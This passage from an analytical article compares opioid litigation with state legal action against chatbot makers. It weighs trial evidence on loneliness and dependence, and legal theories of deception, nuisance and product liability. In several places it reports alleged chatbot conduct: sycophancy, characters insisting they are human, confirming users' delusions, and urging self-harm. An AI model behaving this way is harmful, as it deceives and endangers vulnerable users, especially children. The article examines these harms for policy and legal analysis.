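Tong has not chosen between legislation and lawsuits. After signing the September letter, he said Connecticut was doing everything it could "through legislation and litigation" but needed leadership from Washington.

Lawsuits can uncover facts that legislators need, as the opioid cases did with pill shipment data and McKinsey's records. Legislators can write better rules for chatbots if they know how companies measure engagement and what their safety tests found. They may have to wait for this information, because the documents Kentucky obtained from Character.AI are marked confidential.

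Statutes can also produce evidence for lawsuits. In a letter quoted by StateScoop, opponents of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws argued that without transparency rules, regulators might find even general laws "virtually impossible" to enforce because they could not see enough of how an AI system worked.

A specific statute also makes a violation easier to prove. Under CUTPA alone, Tong would have to persuade a court that it was unfair or deceptive not to remind a child that a chatbot is not human. From January, in cases the reminder rule covers, he would only have to show that the hourly reminder did not appear. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 2,000 Connecticut children, the maximum penalty would be $10 million.

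The "reason to believe" standard could matter even more. A company would struggle to argue that it had no reason to believe a user was a child if the user had told the chatbot they were 13, as Common Sense Media's testers did. Terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" will be harder to apply, and courts will probably have to decide what they mean.

A statute can also protect companies from lawsuits. Senate Bill 5 creates a voluntary programme under which "AI users" can apply to the Department of Consumer Protection for approval, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law presumes that participants comply with the relevant consumer protection and privacy laws, and gives them at least 10 days to correct a problem before the state acts. The phrase "AI users" suggests businesses that use AI rather than develop it. If chatbot makers can also qualify, the law might make it harder for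 Tong to sue an approved company.

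## Do chatbots cause harm as opioids did?

Lawsuits against chatbot makers and laws regulating chatbots are both based on the assumption that chatbots can do serious harm. Death records show the scale of the harm from opioids, and a study of OxyContin's launch provides strong but incomplete evidence of how much of that harm the drug and its marketing caused. Researchers have run several good trials of how chatbots affect fairly mild outcomes such as loneliness, but they know much less about chatbots' effects on psychosis and suicide.

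### The opioid death toll

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts about 806,000 opioid overdose deaths between 1999 and 2023. It dates the surge in heroin deaths to 2010 and the surge in fentanyl deaths to 2013. Opioid overdose deaths fell by about a third, from nearly 80,000 in 2023 to 54,045 in 2024, according to the CDC's *Drug Overdoses*. Most of the 2024 deaths involved fentanyl or similar drugs, and 7,989 involved the group of opioids that includes OxyContin.

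These counts do not show who was responsible. A death certificate can record an opioid without showing whether the person first got it from a doctor who had been misled, a careless doctor or a friend's medicine cabinet. Purdue's defenders blamed other suppliers, doctors and patients, while some economists pointed to worsening economic and social conditions.

*Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* looks for an effect of marketing by comparing US counties that received different amounts of it. Deaths from prescription opioid overdoses were 18% higher for each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the counties varied) in the number of payments companies made to doctors, relative to population. But companies had good reason to spend most where doctors already prescribed a lot, so heavy prescribing may have attracted the marketing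 as well as resulted from it.

### The OxyContin comparison

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) found a way around this problem in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*. OxyContin went on sale in every state in 1996, but California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had "triplicate" rules for tightly controlled drugs. Doctors had to prescribe these drugs on a state-issued form with three copies. They kept one and gave the patient two for the pharmacy, which sent one to a state monitoring agency.

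Doctors disliked the paperwork and scrutiny, and Purdue's market research recommended promoting OxyContin only in states without the rules. California adopted its rules in 1939 and Texas, the last of the five states, in 1982, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, which uses the same comparison to study disparities in overdose deaths. Because the rules predated OxyContin, they were not a response to it, and they created something close to a natural experiment.

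Alpert and colleagues first checked that the five states had received less of the drug. In 2000, suppliers distributed more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in the other states as in these five. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the rules mostly did not cover, were nearly identical in the two groups. Lower demand for painkillers in the five states is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in OxyContin.

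The next step used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in death rate in the other states) − (change in death rate in the five triplicate states)

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups, along with anything that raised deaths equally in both. It gives the right answer only if death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without OxyContin. Nobody can observe that directly, but the trends were similar before 1996, though the five triplicate states had higher death rates then. The table shows how the gap grew after the launch.

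| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year in the other states | Increase over the rate expected under triplicate rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Over the whole period, the gap averaged 4.21 deaths per 100,000 people a year. The other states' actual rate was 12.32, so they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths if they had been triplicate states when OxyContin arrived. For opioid overdoses alone, the reduction would have been 45%.

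The gap kept widening after 2010, when Purdue made OxyContin tablets harder to abuse and some users switched to heroin and later fentanyl. Part of the fentanyl crisis therefore goes back to the pills, which helps justify spending opioid settlement money on people who never took OxyContin.

Michigan and Indiana help rule out the possibility that the forms themselves kept deaths low by making doctors more cautious, whatever Purdue did. Both states ended their triplicate programmes in 1994, and in 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as those in the five triplicate states. After OxyContin's launch, though, overdose deaths in Michigan and Indiana grew almost exactly as in states that had never used the forms. The five triplicate states had all dropped their programmes by 2004, yet their death rates kept growing more slowly.

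Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main reason for the lasting gap. They are probably right, but they had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. They inferred the pattern from company documents and from payments to doctors between 2013 and 2016, which were 44% to 71% higher per person in the other states.

The result also held when the researchers compared only large states, only urban counties, or only states that monitored prescriptions in some way. No combination of five other states had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods. In a rougher calculation, the researchers attribute 79% of the national rise in the overdose death rate since 1996 to OxyContin's introduction and marketing. This is higher than the 34% figure because it is a share of the increase, not of all overdose deaths.

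### Trials of chatbots

Researchers can study chatbots better than opioids in one respect, because they can ask randomly chosen people to use a chatbot for a few weeks, or to stop. They could never have given people OxyContin at random to measure how many died.

In August 2026, *Optimising for Flourishing* still described research on the causal effect of chatbot use as scarce, and noted that a leading trial had no group that abstained from chatbots. That November, Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported the closest thing so far to a comparison of life with and without a chatbot, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

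Researchers recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for money. They randomly assigned each person to do so for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. This is a small effect, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. These participants also saw other people in person more often. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended, but their emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly.

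Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial does not show what happens to someone who treats a chatbot as a companion. Some people who gave it up said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If that explains the result, ChatGPT may make people slightly lonelier because they turn to it for help rather than to other people, which is very different from the emotional manipulation that states allege.

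The study's main weakness is that 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, those who remained would have been lonelier on average, making giving up AI look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts. Another weakness is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness.

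In the earlier trial, which had no group that abstained from using a chatbot, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

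With time spent chatting held constant, people using either voice mode ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. All these differences were small, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 for outcomes scored on four- or five-point scales.

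More worryingly, people who chatted for longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants decided how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the study had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused the drop.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of making a chatbot act more or less like a friend, which is closer to the states' complaints. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, adjusted a model's internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves.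 In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

On scales of 0 to 100, the warm versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, and their interest in future AI companionship by about the same amount. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have brought no benefit rather than caused harm.

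Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the team treats as a sign of developing dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11. This is the best experimental support for the claim that chatbot design can encourage dependence. But the measure relies on people's ratings of their own sadness and enjoyment, and is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

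A smaller trial points in the other direction. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did this daily for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, but the result counts against the claim that companion chatbots hook most people who try them.

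The states complain most about sycophancy, and researchers have barely begun to study its long-term effects in trials. *Optimising for Flourishing* mentions one trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave people more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Zhao and colleagues cite the trial as one of several studies that found little change in psychological well-being.

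None of these trials could rule out rare but severe harm. If chatbots triggered a psychotic episode in one of every 10,000 users each year, there would be 0.2 cases on average in a year-long trial of 2,000 people, so the trial would probably record none. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 cases a year. The two largest trials also studied adults, while many of the lawsuits are about children.

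### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI has the most data on rare events. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly users who showed certain signs of distress. The company had reported more than 800 million weekly users that September, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). The last column shows each share multiplied by 800 million. For example, the figure for suicidal planning is 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million users.

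| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, or show them in more than one week, so adding up the rows or successive weeks would count some people more than once. OpenAI also accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It warned that its estimates could change substantially, but it does not appear to have published newer ones.

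Even if the figure of 1.2 million were exactly right, it would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some people plan suicide without ever using a chatbot. Estimating the harm would require knowing how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, which nobody has measured. If the share among them were also 0.15%, ChatGPT's users would be no worse off than similar people who don't use it. If the share were 0.10%, ChatGPT would have 400,000 more distressed users than expected, and at 0.20% it would have 400,000 fewer.

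Even an excess of harm among chatbot users would not show that chatbots caused it, because distress can lead people to use chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines why people with suicidal thoughts and other serious mental health problems turn to them for support.

The estimates do show that a very large number of vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT, so the quality of its replies matters a great deal. OpenAI tested its replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania. By the company's automated scoring, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the October version did so in 92%. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%.

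The remaining 9% does not apply to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail. Clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the automated scores suggest, counting 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o, an older model. Still, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour considerably in about ten weeks, which helps the states argue that the earlier replies resulted from how OpenAI designed the chatbot.

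### Surveys and studies of sustained use

Many people use chatbots in ways that might be risky. Most of the American teenagers in the survey that Kentucky cited had used AI companions. Among the British adults in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so rules that cover only dedicated companion apps would miss much of this use.

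A single survey cannot show whether chatbots made anyone's life worse. Research on sustained use provides slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less interaction with other people. But a break-up, a job loss or something else could have made people both unhappier and more attached to a chatbot.

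### Reports of delusions and deaths

The most serious harms appear mainly in individual reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Just over half came from people who said chatbots had harmed their mental health, and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Many described delusional beliefs that a chatbot seemed to confirm, often during intensive use. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

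Similar stories from people who do not know each other are a good reason to investigate. They cannot show how common the problem is, because people with good or unremarkable experiences had no reason to fill in the form. It is also hard to establish whether the heavy chatbot use or the mania came first. Someone who is becoming manic may start chatting all night, and relatives may notice the chatting before the other symptoms.

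*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* cites more specific reported cases, in which chatbots told people with managed schizophrenia that their diagnoses were wrong, and those people later relapsed. It also cites a companion chatbot that encouraged a user who was planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A complete chat log could confirm what the chatbot wrote, and doctors could judge whether a patient had been stable beforehand, but they could not know for certain what would have happened without the chatbot.

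The deaths alleged in lawsuits, such as those of Adam Raine and the two children in Kentucky's complaint, are also a poor measure of how many deaths chatbots have caused. A lawsuit can bring together a person's messages, medical history and family testimony in more detail than any survey, but lawyers choose which cases to bring. The count could be too high if some of those people would have died anyway, or too low if some families never looked at a dead relative's chats.

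### How the two records compare

The records of harm from opioids and chatbots differ most on deaths. Officials classify overdose deaths with codes for kinds of drug, which let Alpert and colleagues track heroin and fentanyl deaths separately. There is no such code for chatbot conversations, and there appears to be no official count of deaths linked to them. The known cases are a tiny fraction of the 806,000 opioid deaths, and nothing published suggests that the true number is close to that.

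It is too early to find this very reassuring, though. In 1997, a year after OxyContin's launch, the gap between the two groups of states was only 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people. It reached 2.20 in 2002 and 11.32 in 2017, and the yearly estimates did not become statistically significant until after 2001. ChatGPT has been available for only about four years, and an analyst looking at OxyContin after four years could easily have missed how large the gap would become.

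Chatbots also seem to cause much milder dependence than opioids do. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average score for emotional dependence after a week was 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5. Kirk's results suggest that a minority of users are at greater risk, but no trial has found anything like opioid withdrawal.

If a product causes harm, more of it usually causes more harm. Opioids broadly fit this pattern, since a larger dose is more likely to stop someone breathing. The evidence on chatbots is inconsistent. In Fang's study, heavier users did worse. In Zhao's trial, giving up AI brought more benefit to people who had had their accounts for longer, but not to people who had used it for more minutes a day. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was greatest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest, which some people seem to have found off-putting. The typical model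 released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

Neither the evidence on opioids nor the evidence on chatbots fully accounts for the benefits. Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure how much pain OxyContin relieved. For chatbots, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that companions can reduce loneliness and ease distress, alongside reports of dependence. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI programme designed to support students' mental health and found that loneliness fell faster among those who received it. The effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, and such a programme may do more good than an ordinary chatbot.

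### What a comparable chatbot study would need

The OxyContin study worked because something unrelated to people's health had kept the drug's marketing out of some places. A similar study of chatbots would need places where chatbot use was limited for reasons unrelated to health, and it would have to measure serious outcomes such as hospital visits for self-harm.

New state laws may provide a comparison. Researchers could compare Connecticut with states that have no chatbot rules, before and after its rules take effect in January. But if OpenAI and its competitors make the same changes everywhere, no unchanged states will be left to compare with Connecticut. Although Purdue treated triplicate states differently, a software company may find it easier to treat all states alike.

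Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats for under-18s may give researchers another chance to test for harm. They could check whether hospital visits for self-harm fell among 17-year-olds relative to 18-year-olds after the change. But some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, and most never used Character.AI. If 5% had used it and the change cut those users' risk by a tenth, visits among 17-year-olds would fall by only 0.5%, which would be very hard to detect.

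The most informative study would probably need OpenAI's cooperation. When the company improves how ChatGPT responds to delusions, it could give the new version to a random half of users first. Suppose each half had 10 million people, and one in 10,000 people using the old version went to hospital with psychosis during the study, or about 1,000 people. If the new version prevented a fifth of these cases, the half using it would have about 800, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

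Such a study would test OpenAI's design choices directly, as the OxyContin study tested Purdue's marketing. A comparison with people who avoid chatbots would instead test chatbots as a whole. Linking accounts to medical records would be the hard part, because it would require users' consent and strong privacy protection. OpenAI would also struggle to justify withholding a safer version from half its users for long, so the study would have to be short or test changes whose benefits were still uncertain.

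## Which opioid claims work against a chatbot maker?

The gaps in the evidence on psychosis and suicide matter more for public nuisance and product liability claims, which require much more proof of harm, than for deception claims. A state can win a deception claim without establishing how many people a chatbot harmed, because the claim concerns what the company told the public. Several state supreme courts have rejected nuisance claims even over opioids, where nobody seriously disputed the scale of the crisis.

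### Deception

Connecticut courts use the FTC's three-part test for deception. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers. Consumers must have interpreted it reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. Most other states use similar tests.

This test doesn't require an injury. Individuals who sue under CUTPA must show that they lost money or property, but the state doesn't have to, because it is suing to stop and punish a practice. Suppose a company falsely said it had tested its chatbot on conversations with suicidal teenagers. The state would have to prove what the company said, what tests it ran, and that the difference would matter to parents. It would not have to find a parent who had read the statement, or prove that a particular child would have lived if the company had run the tests.

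Some remedies require a state to prove more. To recover customers' money, it has to connect their payments to the deception. To collect a civil penalty under CUTPA, it must show that the violation was wilful, though under the act it is enough that the company should have known its conduct was unlawful.

Deception claims worked well against Purdue, whose 2007 guilty plea covered much of the same conduct, but they sometimes failed against opioid makers. In 2019 a North Dakota judge dismissed the state's suit against Purdue, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration had approved OxyContin's label. In 2021, after a trial, a California judge ruled for Johnson & Johnson and three other drug makers, finding that several local governments had proved neither false advertising nor a public nuisance.

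A chatbot maker cannot use the defence that worked in North Dakota, because no federal agency approves a label for ChatGPT. It can point to its own disclaimers instead. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. The court relied on the chatbot's warnings to users and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But a warning that answers may be wrong does not correct a false statement about safety testing. Under the FTC's policy, a message aimed at children is also deceptive if it would mislead an ordinary child, even if it would not mislead an adult.

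The best-known ruling on a chatbot maker's liability came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, let most of the case proceed, including a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

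That claim relied on characters that insisted they were real people and on others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that neither is marketing. Goldman considers the characters' insistence part of the chatbot's content and the labels closer to gameplay. The objection is reasonable, but it would not help a company that made false promises about safety on its own website, which is what Kentucky alleges.

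On 7 October 2026 Coleman also made public some of Kentucky's evidence about what Character.AI knew, by filing an unredacted version of the complaint. It describes a March 2025 email to the company's help centre in which a user reported that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge, according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. One email cannot show how often this happened, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats in the filing are unclear. But user reports like this one can show what a company should have known if it went on calling its product safe.

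### Unfairness

Connecticut courts decide whether a practice is unfair by asking whether it offends an established public policy, whether it is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. A practice can be unfair if it clearly meets one of these criteria or meets all three to a lesser degree. An injury counts only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it and the benefits of the practice do not outweigh it.

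Unfairness claims fit the opioid distributors and pharmacies better than deception claims did, because the main complaint against them was that they had supplied too many pills. But they settled most of the states' claims before a court ruled, so those cases offer little precedent.

A state suing a chatbot maker would need evidence that the product injures consumers in general, but not that it caused a particular death. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, which still influences state courts, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, and so can an unjustified risk to health or safety. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count. The slight increase in loneliness that researchers have measured would therefore be a poor basis for a claim, and failures to respond safely to suicidal users would be a much better one.

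A company would reply that its chatbot's benefits outweigh such failures. If the comparison is between everything ChatGPT does for its users and the harm to a few of them, OpenAI has a good chance of winning. A state can avoid that comparison by challenging one feature at a time. For example, it is hard to name a benefit of letting a chatbot tell a 13-year-old that it is a real person, and a child cannot easily avoid being deceived.

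From January, the companion chatbot rules in Senate Bill 5 will often let Connecticut skip this weighing of costs and benefits.

### Public nuisance

A government suing for public nuisance has to show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, and that the defendant caused or controlled the interference. Courts disagreed about whether selling opioids could meet this test. The table lists the main appeals court decisions.

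| Court and year | Who sued whom | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma Supreme Court, 2021 | Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson | Reversed a $465 million judgment | Nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product |
| Ohio Supreme Court, 2024 | Two counties against pharmacy chains | Rejected the claim | Ohio's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on products |
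| Federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, against three distributors | Revived the claim | West Virginia's courts would probably allow it |
| Maryland Supreme Court, 2026 | Anne Arundel County against pharmacies and drug benefit managers | Rejected the claim | No public right was at stake, and regulators already governed the trade |

The law firm Dechert adds Maine to the states whose highest courts have rejected such claims. But governments won some trials. In December 2021, a New York jury found Teva liable for public nuisance in a case brought by the state and two counties.

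The West Virginia case shows how uncertain the law remains. A federal trial judge ruled for the distributors in 2022, partly because he thought nuisance law did not cover the sale of products. The appeals court asked West Virginia's highest court for guidance, but that court declined to answer. The appeals court had to predict what the state court would have said, and it sent the case back for further proceedings.

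#### Maryland's reasoning

The Maryland decision is the most recent of these and has the broadest reasoning. A federal judge asked the state's highest court whether licensed dispensing of a controlled drug, or running insurance plans that cover it, could be a public nuisance. Justice Booth (2026) wrote the opinion in *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*, which held that neither could be. Reed Smith's *Maryland law does not cower instead public nuisance bites the dust* quotes the opinion at length. The firm's lawyers have fought product nuisance suits for nearly 30 years and are openly delighted by the ruling, but the quoted passages are clear enough.

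Booth found that harm to many individuals differs from harm to a right that everyone shares. A concurring judge illustrated the difference with contaminated drinking water, which affects everyone who comes into contact with it, while opioids harm only some of the people who take them. The court also worried that a right to be free from the misuse of lawful products would expose an "endless list" of manufacturers and sellers to liability.

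The opinion also recounted how the American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law influence many judges, replaced the word "criminal" with "unreasonable" in its definition of a public nuisance in 1972. That change opened the way for suits over tobacco, guns and eventually opioids. The institute's newer summary excludes most claims over products and recommends product liability law for mass harms, or legislation if that proves inadequate. The Maryland court adopted the narrower view. It held that governments had never been able to recover damages for a public nuisance in the state, although they could ask for an injunction.

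In April, the ruling led the same court to throw out a verdict that Baltimore had won against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026). Andre Davis, a former federal judge who was once Baltimore's chief lawyer, told The Daily Record (2026) that nuisance claims were still possible after "very careful case-by-case analysis".

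#### What these rulings mean for chatbots

Some of the reasoning helps OpenAI less than it helped drug companies. The Oklahoma court stressed that a manufacturer has no control over a product after selling it, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can quickly change it for every user. Maryland's judges deferred to a detailed system for regulating controlled drugs, and no comparable system exists for chatbots.

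Ohio's ruling creates an awkward choice for OpenAI. The company has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, which would help it defend against product liability claims. But Ohio's statute blocks nuisance claims about products, so if ChatGPT isn't one, the statute may not protect OpenAI.

The states' most serious problem is the requirement to show that a public right was violated. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself seriously harms him and his family, but on Maryland's reasoning even thousands of such cases would not add up to a violation of a public right. California's suit over AI agents may be stronger. Computer networks that everyone depends on resemble a public road more than a private conversation does, and California mainly wants safer testing, which is similar to the traditional remedy of an order to stop the harmful conduct.

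The strength of a nuisance claim also depends on the state. California's courts have upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Florida looks less promising, since an appeals court there rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers in 2001, partly because they did not control what happened to the guns after selling them. Florida's own judges will now hear its case against OpenAI, because a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

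Timing helped the states in the opioid litigation. The distributors and Johnson & Johnson announced their $26 billion agreement in July 2021, four months before Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled. A chatbot maker negotiating now knows how several opioid nuisance cases ended and will probably offer less to settle a nuisance claim.

### Connecticut's ruling on remote harm

In January 2019, in *City of New Haven v. Purdue Pharma*, Judge Thomas Moukawsher of the Connecticut Superior Court dismissed suits by 37 cities and towns that wanted drug companies to repay what the opioid crisis had cost them.

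Moukawsher found the link between the companies and those costs too remote. The cities argued that companies misled doctors, doctors wrote prescriptions, some patients became addicted, and the cities then paid for ambulances, policing and treatment. The judge followed a 2001 decision in which the Connecticut Supreme Court stopped Bridgeport from suing gun makers over the cost of gun violence. So many people and events came between the companies and the cities' costs that a court could hardly work out which costs each company should pay.

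This decision may not hinder Tong. A Superior Court ruling does not bind other judges, and Moukawsher distinguished the cities' suits from enforcement actions that a statute authorises the government to bring, as CUTPA does. If Tong sought penalties and an injunction, he would not have to trace a city's ambulance bill back to a company.

The problem could return if Connecticut asked a chatbot maker to pay for mental health care. The causal chain would be shorter than it was for opioids, because a chatbot talks to the user directly, without a doctor. But the state would still have to separate the costs caused by the chatbot from those caused by illness, family troubles and everything else in a person's life.

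Two months after Moukawsher's decision, the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) that families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School could sue a rifle maker under CUTPA over how it had advertised the weapon. Although the rifle was a legal product and a criminal had carried out the shooting, the court treated unlawful advertising as a separate wrong.

### Product liability

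In a product liability case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant sold a product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect can be a flaw in the design, a flaw in how the company made a particular item, or a missing or inadequate warning.

These claims were not central to the states' opioid cases, and patients who brought them often lost because the drugs worked as intended, regulators had approved them, and a drug maker normally has to warn the doctor instead of the patient. Judges also blamed users. In 2003 a federal judge in Florida ruled for Purdue over the death of a man who had abused OxyContin, finding that the abuse had caused his death. OpenAI has used a version of this defence, claiming that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

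Courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The lack of age checks and reporting tools could therefore be a defect. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app.

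Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its content "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection goes too far for features like age checks, which a court can assess without reading any chats. It is stronger against claims about sycophancy, because a chatbot's tendency to agree is part of its design, but users encounter it only through what the chatbot writes.

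Product liability will probably be more useful to families than to attorneys general. A family has an identifiable injury and a chat history to compare with it. A state suing over thousands of users would have to prove causation for each user or show it statistically, and the large comparison of chatbot versions that could provide those statistics does not yet exist.

### The free speech defence

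AI companies can raise two federal defences that were of little use to opioid makers. One is that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Calvert argues that if it does, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement.

Character.AI and Google raised this defence in *Garcia*, emphasising the public's right to receive information. Conway agreed that they could invoke their users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She faulted the companies for not explaining why words strung together by a language model would qualify.

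Goldman finds this plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. The free speech group FIRE reaches the same conclusion in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, so its output carries their expression. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* also reports a practical argument that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

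The critics are probably right that courts will eventually give chatbot output some protection, because the alternative would let officials dictate a chatbot's political answers. But people can still sue over defamation and fraud, which also consist of words. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made. She said the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

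Character.AI and Google settled *Garcia* in January 2026, Horwitz reports, before any appeals court had ruled. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

In a case now before another federal court in Florida, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She argued in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

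A California ruling on social media may help the states indirectly. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a law restricting addictive feeds for children. He reasoned that an algorithm showing users more of what they already like does not express the company's own views. The companies have appealed. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because a feed selects other people's posts while a chatbot writes new text.

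A state's safest way around the free-speech defence is to sue over the company's own marketing. The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. If OpenAI misdescribed its safety tests, a court could penalise it without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

### Section 230

The other federal defence is Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so the defence depends largely on who creates a chatbot's answer.

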